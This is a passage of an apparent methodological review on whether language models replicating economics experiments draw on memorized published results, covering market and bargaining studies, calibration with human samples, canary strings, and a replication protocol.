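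Traders could hold cash, which earned 5 per cent interest per period, or shares, which paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. A share was worth 14 throughout, because its average dividend of 0.7 equalled the interest on 14 units of cash and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 after period 30. People still tend to bid the price up in such markets until it crashes.

Henning and colleagues report the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the price and the share's value of 14. Its square root, a typical distance from that value, was about 21 for the average human price, more than the share was worth. It was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 1.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.4 for Mistral Large, 4.2 for Grok-2 and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. Only the Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 prices moved much with the human price, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.49. Grok-2's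 price rose and crashed, while GPT-3.5's kept rising.

When all six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two of the three markets and formed a modest bubble in the third. Three markets per condition is a small sample. Henning and colleagues also label the models loosely. They class Mistral Large as closest to human behaviour because prices in its markets rose and then crashed, although the correlation with the average human price path was −0.11.

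Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not copy the human bubble. But a trader can keep to a price of 14 without much reasoning, because the experimenters buy the shares back at that price. Memory could even have helped the models avoid a bubble, since textbooks present these bubbles as a mistake. A model that had learned this might behave differently from people because it remembered what they had done.

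del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, reran a 2009 experiment in which six participants forecast a price for 50 periods. Their average forecast f determines the next price p, apart from a little random noise. With positive feedback, as in a stock market where optimism drives prices up,

p = (20/21)(f + 3).

With negative feedback, as in farming, where an expected high price leads to more production and so to a lower price,

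p = (20/21)(123 − f).

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60 in both markets, so 60 is the equilibrium. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and April 2024, using wording close to the original instructions. They compared three markets of each type with three human ones.

With negative feedback, prices in human markets typically reached 60 within ten periods, compared with 10 to 15 periods for GPT-4 and about 25 for GPT-3.5. With positive feedback, prices in human markets swung widely and only sometimes settled. Prices also swung widely with GPT-3.5, but more slowly, while with GPT-4 they soon settled slightly above 60. Like people, both models followed trends under positive feedback but not under negative feedback. The models reproduced the main contrast between the two markets, though their forecasting strategies varied less than people's.

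If the models had memorized the equilibrium price of 60, a group of them could have forecast it from the start and reached it at once. Instead, when feedback was negative, they tended to forecast close to the last price. If they had all forecast exactly the last price, each deviation from 60 would have changed sign and shrunk by only a twenty-first per period, so a gap of 10 would still have been about 6 after ten periods. GPT-4 also converged when its prompt included its reasoning from the last three rounds, but not when it included only the latest round. Recall of a memorized 60 would not have depended on that setting. The models could still have learned the general pattern that people follow trends in speculative markets, and the instructions identified the kind of market.

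### Dividing money

In allocation and bargaining games, each decision comes from one model, so it is easier to compare with what that model might have memorized. Horton and colleagues had four models play the dictator games that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002. This is the clearest case because the models had almost certainly been trained on the 2002 paper. Each model played each game 100 times without a persona (an assigned identity or set of values).

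In one game, the dictator can take 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave 700. A purely selfish dictator takes the 600. One who wants the largest total takes the 500, because the sum is then 1,200 instead of 900. Sixty-seven per cent of people took the 600. In another game, the dictator can take 700 and leave 200, or take 600 and leave 600, and only 27 per cent of people took the 700. People's choices therefore fit neither rule. Llama leaned towards selfishness, and the other three models leaned towards the largest total.

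The models chose differently when given a one-sentence persona, such as caring only about one's own payoff, and followed it almost perfectly. Horton and colleagues then mixed selfish, fair and efficient personas in the proportions that best matched the human choices, which for GPT-4o were 53, 10 and 37 per cent. On a set of two-stage games, the mixtures cut the average squared error from 0.182 to 0.094. Those games come from the same 2002 paper, so the improvement does not show how well the method works on games the models cannot have learned.

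A single model can also match theory in one game and depart from it in the next. In the $100 ultimatum game run by Wang and colleagues, the lowest offer GPT-4o would accept was $1 in all 100 runs. This matches the theory for a player who cares only about money, and is less than human responders demanded. In the dictator game, however, GPT-4o always gave away $50, although the same theory predicts that a player will give nothing. People gave less than $50 on average.

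Recall of the selfish theory would explain accepting $1 but not offering $50. A trained habit of being agreeable would explain both, since each choice leaves the other player well off. A mixture of motives would also explain both. One could be a preference for larger totals, since rejecting an offer destroys the whole $100. GPT-4o tended to show this preference in Horton and colleagues' games. A model may therefore give the answer the theory predicts for reasons unrelated to the theory.

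GPT-4o also passed what Wang and colleagues call a Turing test in every game. The test takes one decision from the model and one from a person, and compares how likely each is under the human distribution. A model that always gives the most common human answer can never lose this comparison, so it could pass by repeating a single memorised answer, although no group of people behaves so uniformly. On Wang and colleagues' measure of spread, GPT-4o scored 0.054 and people scored 0.231.

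In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models on an experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran in northeast India and published in 2011. Human proposers in that experiment offered a smaller share as the sum to be divided rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Polachek and colleagues call two of their models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the identifiers they list belong to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the names used here.

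| Sum to divide (rupees) | People | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 50% | 23% | 6% | 6% |
| 200 | 17% | 44% | 37% | 1% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 43% | 8% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 20,000 | 12% | 42% | 14% | 0.1% | 3% |

Polachek and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily as the stakes rose to the fifth level, 200,000 rupees, and its offers were tiny. Claude Opus 4.5's average offer across all stakes was close to the human average, but its offers varied erratically. Half of the ten models gave more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game, even though the recipient can't reject a dictator's split.

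Low offers in this experiment are poor evidence that a model recalled the theory, because a model that offers one rupee may be following advice in the instructions. Andersen and colleagues wanted low offers, so they explained in the instructions that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount and that the proposer should therefore offer the minimum.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, and the two examples that Polachek and colleagues print both include recalled research. In each, the model had to divide 20 rupees. Its reasoning referred to earlier studies of the ultimatum game, including the claims that typical offers are 30 to 40 per cent and that people often reject less than 20 per cent, and it then chose to offer 5 rupees. That offer, 25 per cent of the total, is almost exactly the human average for this stake in India, but the match seems to be a coincidence because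 the figures in the reasoning were those of the wider literature. Such recall did not usually determine the offer, since the model's most common offer was one rupee. Written reasoning need not reflect what produced an answer, and two examples cannot show how often recall occurred.

Another result points to the same kind of memory. Polachek and colleagues asked every model to respond as if it were human, and in a second version of the prompt they repeated the request just before the answer. With the reminder, Claude Opus 4.5's average offer rose from about 20 per cent to about 40 per cent and hardly varied with the stake. Forty per cent is the usual figure in the literature on the ultimatum game, but the people in this experiment offered about half that, so the reminder moved the model's offers away from theirs and towards the published figure. A general habit of fairness could also explain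 the increase, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's offers fell after the same reminder.

### Experiments where models share the human bias

Models reproduce many published effects, including some that simple economic theory does not predict. In a 1988 experiment, people dividing a safety budget between cars and highways favoured whichever split the question presented as the current one. Horton and colleagues found the same bias in five models. Presenting a split as the current one multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.4 for GPT-4o and 2.5 for GPT-4.

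In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave several models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families the tasks from nine published experiments on managers' decisions. The models reproduced most of the effects. For example, they set a higher minimum price in an auction when there were more bidders, as people do, although in the standard theory the best minimum price does not depend on the number of bidders. The prompts told the models only to maximise profit and did not hint at any bias.

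The distributions of answers matched much less well. Models often got the direction of an effect right but did not reproduce the spread of human decisions or the extreme ones. A model would behave this way if it had learned the direction of the effect from a paper's abstract, but also if it had picked up the same bias from ordinary human writing, or if the wording of the task produced the bias in any reader. Any of these could also explain the human-like traits that *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory* reports in GPT-4 bidders across more than 1,000 auctions.

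### What a mismatch rules out

The table compares the market and bargaining studies. For Chupilkin, the human result comes from earlier posted-offer experiments.

| Study | Human result | Theoretical prediction | Model behaviour | Memory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Yuan: double auction | Prices settle near $2.00 | $2.00 | Average near $2.00 but no steady convergence | None reported |
| Struski and colleagues: double auction | Prices settle near $2.00 | $2.00, six trades | Wide scatter; only GPT-5.4 mini moves steadily closer | None reported |
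| Chupilkin: posted offers | Prices higher than in double auctions | 65 to 70 | Prices well below 65 | None reported |
| Henning and colleagues: asset market | Bubble, then crash | 14 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o near 14; Grok-2 closest to people | None reported |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues: price forecasts | Quick settling with negative feedback, swings with positive | 60 | Similar contrast; GPT-4 steadier than people with positive feedback | None reported |
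| Horton and colleagues: dictator games | Mixed choices | Take the most for oneself | Llama mostly selfish; three models favour the largest total | Only for the snow-shovel question |
| Wang and colleagues: ultimatum responder | Demand more than the minimum | Accept any positive offer | GPT-4o accepts $1 every time | None reported |
| Polachek and colleagues: ultimatum proposer | Offers fall from 24% to 12% as stakes rise | Smallest possible offer | From almost nothing to about half | None reported, but two reasoning texts cite earlier studies |

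Most of these results count against the simplest form of contamination, in which a model repeats what the original participants did. If GPT-4o had copied the participants, it would have driven share prices far above 14 and turned down $1. The evidence is strongest for the dictator games, because the training data almost certainly included them.

A model may be drawing on what it has learned about such experiments even when its answers don't match the original data. A model that had learned only the theory would price the share at 14 and accept $1, as GPT-4o did. A model that had learned a general finding from many similar studies might offer 40 per cent in an experiment where people offered 19. Habits from later training, such as a preference for even splits, can also keep a model's answers from matching a result that it could recite if asked.

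A mismatch in a market is even weaker evidence about recall than a mismatch in a single decision. The price depends on 22 traders and on the rules for matching their offers, so a group could fail to reach $2.00 even if every trader had memorized that figure.

Model size offers some evidence on whether models behave like people because they recall human results. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorise more text, so if recall were the cause, larger models should usually behave more like people. But in Struski and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 mini behaved more like Smith's traders than GPT-5.4 did, though they warn that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of size. In the asset market, GPT-3.5 also followed the human price path far more closely than GPT-4o did. This evidence is inconclusive, because larger models also learn the theory better and may follow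 it instead of the human results. The pattern also reversed in the forecasting experiment with negative feedback, where GPT-4 behaved more like people than the smaller model did.

The models are mostly old. The forecasting study used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023, and the asset-market and dictator studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Chupilkin's models and the newest ones Polachek and colleagues tested date from 2025. Only Struski and colleagues used models from 2026, and GPT-5.4 is a generation behind the GPT-6 models in Foster's and Wan and Zhu's experiments. Newer models infer the purpose of a published design more often, according to *The PIMMUR Principles*, so they have more opportunity to use what they remember. They may also be better at working out a profitable trade from the numbers in the prompt.

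## Designing and publishing a study when leakage cannot be ruled out

For most current models, a researcher cannot prove that a published experiment was not in the training data. A study that reuses the experiment may still be worth running, because leakage weakens some claims much more than others.

Leakage matters least when a study only describes what a model did. GPT-4o accepted $1 in all 100 of the ultimatum games that Wang and colleagues ran, and that remains true of GPT-4o under those instructions whether or not the behavior came from published studies. The result is misleading only if readers use it to predict how GPT-4o would bargain in other settings.

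A claim that a model reasons from its payoffs is more vulnerable to leakage, since a memorized answer can be identical to a calculated one. Ludwig and colleagues cite a language model that reliably computed (9/5)x + 32, the familiar conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed on (7/5)x + 31. Current models can do both calculations, but success on a famous task is still weak evidence that a model can do similar ones.

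Hullman and colleagues, who build on Ludwig and colleagues' framework, argue that a researcher can claim a model stands in for people in new settings only if there is no leakage and the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares. Suppose two groups of people both donate $20 on average, and a model predicts $21 for one and $19 for the other. Its average error is zero, but the simulated study finds a $2 difference that does not exist. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90 per cent accurate biased an estimate by about 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

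Piloting a study with a model is safer, because the human study that follows can expose the model's mistakes. Horton and colleagues recommend simulated pilots as a cheap way to see whether answers depend on the wording and to plan sample sizes. But leakage can hide faults in a design. A model whose training data included the Plott–Smith experiment might follow a rule that the researcher accidentally left out of the instructions, so the omission would cause problems only in the human session. Models also tend to overestimate effects, and a researcher who plans for an effect twice its true size will recruit only about a quarter of the participants needed.

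Pilots are a poor way to screen hypotheses for the same reason. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and a model shows an effect for 81 per cent of the true ones and 83 per cent of the false ones, the highest rates in Cui and colleagues' reruns. Then 81 true hypotheses and 747 false ones would pass the pilot. Just under 10 per cent of those would be true, which is no better than the 10 per cent before screening.

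Ludwig and colleagues are stricter about using models to generate hypotheses. They treat hypothesis generation as a prediction problem, which requires no leakage, because a model could otherwise output a published finding that looks new.

### Is knowledge of the literature a flaw?

Horton and colleagues think a simulation should draw on published research. They say models learn about people from both the social science literature and everything else people write. One example of the latter is a biblical proverb about a buyer who criticizes the goods and then boasts about the purchase, which captures something about bargaining without any theory. But they consider the literature necessary in many settings, because researchers have spent decades working out patterns, such as a concern for fairness, that any general model of people should use.

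They compare two economics students who both rely on memory. One has memorised that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and can't solve the game when the payoffs change. The other has memorised what an equilibrium is and can find one in a new game.

Horton and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite danger, that knowledge of the literature can make brittle simulations look robust because a model may repeat memorised results. Testing a model on a published study cannot settle the disagreement over whether it has memorised particular results or learned general patterns of behaviour, since either would let it answer the original question correctly. The literature also contains mistakes, and a model that had learned a famous finding would probably still predict it even if it later failed to replicate. That prediction would count as a success in a comparison with the original paper.

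Their argument is therefore sound for prediction, as long as the researcher tests the predictions on new material. It does not support the claim that a model worked out a market for itself, because a stored principle could produce the same behaviour.

### Models with open training data

The most direct remedy is to use a model whose training data anyone can search. Hullman and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to replace human answers with simulated ones must use such models, train their own, or study only settings that they can show are newer than the training data. But the large closed models have imitated people best. Horton and colleagues consider open models unsuitable for many simulations for now, although they see the gap between open and closed models narrowing.

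Open training data can still be contaminated, because developers usually filter out only a list of named benchmarks, and economic experiments are rarely on it. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which documents the training of a very small model on a single graphics card, names six benchmarks, mostly of science questions and common sense. The filter rejected training examples that shared a run of 13 tokens with an item from these benchmarks and also passed a threshold for overall overlap. In the final stage it removed 23 examples. It would not have removed the Plott–Smith instructions, which are not in any of the six benchmarks. The paper describes the filter as an engineering control, not a proof of zero contamination.

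Finding no match in a model's training data also does not rule out leakage. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can complete a passage word for word even when no training document shares a long enough run of words with it to count as a copy. Researchers should therefore run the recall tests on open models too.

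### Sampling from a defined set of games

Instead of trying to exclude leaked material, a researcher can limit its influence to its share of the possible test cases. Manning and Horton did this with 883,320 variants of the 11–20 game, built from six features: the lowest and highest permitted numbers, the size of the bonus, the rule for winning it, the gap between choices that some of those rules require, and the rule for guaranteed points. They fixed their prompts months before they drew the 1,500 games that people played, so they could not have tuned the prompts to those games.

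Memorised games do not bias the result, because a random sample includes them in proportion to their share of the set. Suppose a model has memorised 20 games in a set of 1,000. It predicts those 20 with 100 per cent accuracy and the other 980 with 60 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy on the whole set is 60.8 per cent, and random samples will give that figure on average. A researcher who picked ten famous games might measure 100 per cent.

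The method makes three assumptions. The researcher must draw the games at random from the whole set, with known probabilities. People must be randomly assigned to games and answer independently. Each model compared must give a nonzero probability to every answer people give, because the score uses the logarithm of that probability, which is minus infinity at zero.

The draw was less even than Manning and Horton intended. They report a very minor miscalculation, but by their figures, games whose bonus rule ignores the gap made up about 60 per cent of the games drawn and only about 30 per cent of the full set. They found that the results depended little on the bonus rule, so the main conclusion probably stands. Because the selection probabilities are known, reweighting the games would correct the imbalance.

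Their framework also shows how to spend a budget for participants. With n games and m people per game, the variance of the estimated difference between two models is

(A + B/m) / n,

where A measures how much the difference varies between games and B how much it varies between people in the same game. Suppose A is 4, B is 9 and the researcher can afford 300 people. With 300 games and one person in each, the standard error is about 0.21. With ten games and 30 people in each, it is about 0.66. Many games with few players are much better than the reverse.

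For a market, the set could combine four possible numbers of buyers, four of sellers, 50 schedules of values and costs, three commissions and two trading rules, for a total of 4,800 markets. Hundreds of these can be run cheaply with language models, but human sessions are expensive because each needs a whole group of traders and counts as a single observation.

The guarantee covers only the set the researcher defined. If every market in it has a commission and stable costs, the result does not extend to markets that lack either. The guarantee also does not explain why the model predicted well, so it supports claims about prediction but not about reasoning.

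### Calibrating with a human sample

Hullman and colleagues favour statistical calibration for research that aims to confirm a hypothesis about people. The researcher collects answers from some people, has the model predict those same answers, and uses the errors to correct a much larger set of predictions.

Suppose a researcher wants to know the average first asking price of human sellers in a market where each seller draws a cost sheet at random. Five people take part, and the model predicts each person's first asking price from their cost sheet.

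| Seller | Price asked (cents) | Model's prediction | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 54 | −4 |
| 2 | 72 | 60 | −12 |
| 3 | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| 4 | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| 5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Average | 64 | 59 | −5 |

The researcher then draws 1,000 more sheets from the same source and has the model predict a price for each. These predictions average 57 cents. Since the model was 5 cents too low on average for the people whose answers are known, the researcher adds 5 cents and gets an estimate of 62 cents.

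The same correction can start from the human average. The five sellers asked 64 on average, but the model expected their sheets to produce prices 2 cents higher than sheets in general, 59 against 57. The five people probably drew slightly expensive sheets, so the researcher takes off 2 cents and again gets 62. In prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that Hullman and colleagues describe, the formula is

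estimate = H − λ(M₁ − M₂),

where H is the human average, M₁ is the model's average prediction for the same people, and M₂ is its average for the larger group. The weight λ determines how much the predictions count. At λ = 1 the estimate is 62, and at λ = 0 it is 64, the human average alone. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For these figures the best value is about 0.68, which gives 62.6. A real study would need far more than five people to estimate either the error or λ reliably.

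Calibration can work with a model that is inaccurate or has learned the instructions, but not with one that was trained on the answers used to correct it. If the model had memorised the five sellers' answers, its errors on them would be zero and the researcher would add nothing to 57, even though the model was still 5 cents too low for everyone else. The researcher therefore has to recruit new people instead of using the 1978 participants' answers as the human sample.

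The gains so far are small. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. Another project, which used 100 human survey answers, gained up to 14 per cent.

For a simple average, the effective number of human answers is

n / (1 − r²N/(N + n)),

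where n is the number of human answers, N is the number of extra predictions and r is the correlation between the model's predictions and individual people's answers. A gain of 13 per cent with the numbers in the moral dilemma project corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. At that correlation, even unlimited predictions would raise the gain only to about 14 per cent. The correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues reported for survey experiments does not promise more, because it compares average effects across treatments, not individual answers.

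Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the model's errors would be just as happy using the human data alone. In a market experiment, the answer will often be yes. Traders in a session influence one another, so five sessions of ten people provide five independent observations of the market price, not 50.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Claim it can support |
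|---|---|---|
| Open training data | The search would find copies and paraphrases | The model had not learned this material |
| Random sample from a defined set | Known sampling probabilities; new human answers | How well the model predicts people across that set |
| Calibration | New human answers from the population of interest | What people do, with somewhat better precision |

### Publishing the instructions

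A reader cannot judge an LLM experiment without the exact prompts. Researchers can try dozens of prompts and report only the one that worked. Horton and colleagues call this prompt hacking and recommend testing many variations and publishing all the code. But publishing a clean copy of the text, as Wang and colleagues did when they reprinted the Plott–Smith instructions, may also add it to the training data of later models.

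Researchers have several ways to limit this exposure.

| Option | What others can check | Protection from later training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Everything at once | None | Copies spread |
| Delayed release | Everything, after the delay | Until the release date | Errors stay hidden in the meantime |
| Access on request | Everything, if the authors reply | Partial | Recipients can repost the file |
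| Marker string | Everything at once | Depends on developers | Copies can lose the marker |
| Fresh parameters | The method at once, the figures afterwards | Good for numbers, none for wording or design | Each replication uses different figures |

Delaying release of the materials file suits a team that plans follow-up studies. The team can immediately publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered it. When the team releases the file, readers can check it against the hash to confirm that it is the one used in the study.

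Providing study details only on request often protects less than it seems to, because the public description reveals the design. When Wang and colleagues registered two follow-up experiments with human participants in July 2026, the registry withheld some details and let readers request them. But the public page describes the tasks, the number of rounds, the answer formats and the sample sizes of 300 and 200. A model trained on that page could learn most of the design, though not the exact wording.

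Generating new parameters for every run works well for markets, where the important numbers are on the sheets. The researcher publishes the program that draws values and costs and releases the figures after each run, and a later team uses the program to draw new figures. Manning and Horton have posted the 1,500 games they used, but a new uniform draw of 1,500 from the set they sampled would include only two or three of those games on average.

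### Do developers respect marker strings?

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a long, unique sequence of characters that researchers put in a file so that developers can find the file and leave it out of training. The practice became popular in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, a 2025 survey, points out that a marker works only if developers know about it and choose to act on it.

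The evidence that canary strings keep documents out of training data is poor. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a LessWrong post, lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as having reproduced the BIG-bench string. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, found that Gemini 3 could do so reliably. A model that can recite the string was almost certainly trained on text that contained it. That text may have been blog posts or discussions that quote the string rather than the tests themselves, but a filter that removed every document containing the string would have removed those too.

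Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company deliberately does not filter on the string and instead searches for the text of the test questions. Someone with direct knowledge of Gemini replied to the LessWrong post that this method is stronger because it also catches copies without the string. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* argues for using both methods. Anthropic's case is harder to explain because its public statements suggest that it does filter on such strings.

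Google's method may well be better for famous benchmarks, but it is of little use to an economist. A developer can search for test questions only if it has a list of them, and the instructions for a market experiment are unlikely to be on that list. A marker can flag a file the developer doesn't know about, and it is easy to add. If the marker contains the BIG-bench string within a longer one, as those of many later benchmarks do, developers who filter only on the BIG-bench string may exclude the file too.

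If a later model can complete the unique part of the marker, its training data included the file or something that quoted it. Weinberg (2026), in *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data*, proposes hidden markers that let owners prove in this way that a developer used their documents. Hidden markers do not help developers who want to exclude a file, and they change the text, so the researcher should keep an unmarked version for the experiment. Visible markers should also appear only in the deposited file, because in the prompt they might reveal to the model that it is being tested.

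No marker can help with the original Plott–Smith instructions, which have circulated without one for decades.

### A protocol for replicating Plott and Smith

A researcher may want to claim that language models trade at different prices under oral and posted bids because they respond to the trading rule, not because they recall the 1978 study. The steps below start with the easiest checks, and the researcher decides how to interpret the prices before seeing them.

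1. **Register the study.** State the claim, the analysis, the number of sessions and the result that would count against the claim. Obtain the buyers' instructions and the rules of both markets from the original article, since the open copies lack them.

2. **Choose the models.** Include at least one with searchable training data and one leading closed model. Record the exact versions, and switch off web search and any memory of earlier conversations. Wang and colleagues advise using the default temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and fixing the random seed. They also advise against assigning personas, which significantly changed decisions in 36 per cent of their comparisons in behavioural games.

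3. **Search for the text.** Look for the distinctive strings in the open corpus, with control strings, and read the matching documents.

4. **Test recall.** In separate conversations, run the completion and gap tests with matched control passages, then ask about the study and its results alongside invented studies. These tests show what each model could bring to the market, and a failure does not excuse the researcher from the later steps.

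5. **Check understanding.** Ask each model to calculate profits and apply both trading rules, using figures that appear in no published version. Exclude models that fail, and report that they did.

6. **Run the main markets.** Use four conditions: the original or a new wording, each with oral or posted bids. Draw new values and costs for each session and use the same draws in all four conditions. Give every trader its own conversation, one period at a time. When Wang and colleagues put 25 decisions about risk into a single prompt, the consistency score of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.980 to 0.739.

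7. **Add a condition in which recall is certain.** Repeat some sessions with a summary of the published finding in the prompt. If even this does not change the prices, the comparison of wordings cannot detect an effect of recall.

8. **Make the remembered theory costly.** Run a market in which one trader controls a whole side and earns less at the competitive price.

9. **Recruit people if the claim is about people.** Run new human sessions on a random sample of the same markets, and use them to measure or correct the model's errors.

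The main comparison is between the treatment's effect under the original wording and its effect under the new wording. Suppose posted bids lower the average price by 6 cents with the original wording and by 2 cents with the new one. The original wording then accounts for 4 cents of the 6-cent effect. If average prices vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 4 cents, the researcher needs about 32 sessions in each of the four conditions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. This calculation assumes that sessions are independent. Matching the draws across conditions should reduce the number needed somewhat.

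| Result | Reasonable interpretation |
|---|---|
| Same gap with both wordings; the summary changes prices | The original wording probably did not trigger recall that mattered |
| Larger gap with the original wording; the summary moves prices the same way | Recall probably contributed |
| Same gap with both wordings; the summary changes nothing | The test cannot settle whether recall mattered |
| Traders choose the competitive price in step 8 when another pays more | They may be following remembered theory, or may have failed to find the better price |

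An equal gap could still come from general knowledge of how posted prices work, which the model could apply under any wording. A larger gap with the original wording could also mean that the new wording was harder to follow, so the study again needs rewritten unpublished instructions as a control.

The paper should report prices, volume, efficiency and first offers for every session, including those that failed to converge. It should give the full results of the recall tests, with refusals counted separately, and the share of invalid answers. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published studies and found that only four reported this share. The paper should also list every model and prompt the researcher tried. Ludwig and colleagues found that the choice of model and prompt could change the size, sign and statistical significance of an estimate when there was no human sample to check it against.

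The researcher can publish the prompts containing the original instructions at once, along with the program that draws the sheets, because withholding those instructions would gain nothing. The new wording is worth protecting because it serves as the control, and it can't serve that purpose for any later model trained on it. The researcher can give it to referees, publish its hash with the paper, and release the file with a marker once the planned follow-ups are complete. Later teams will then need to write their own new version.
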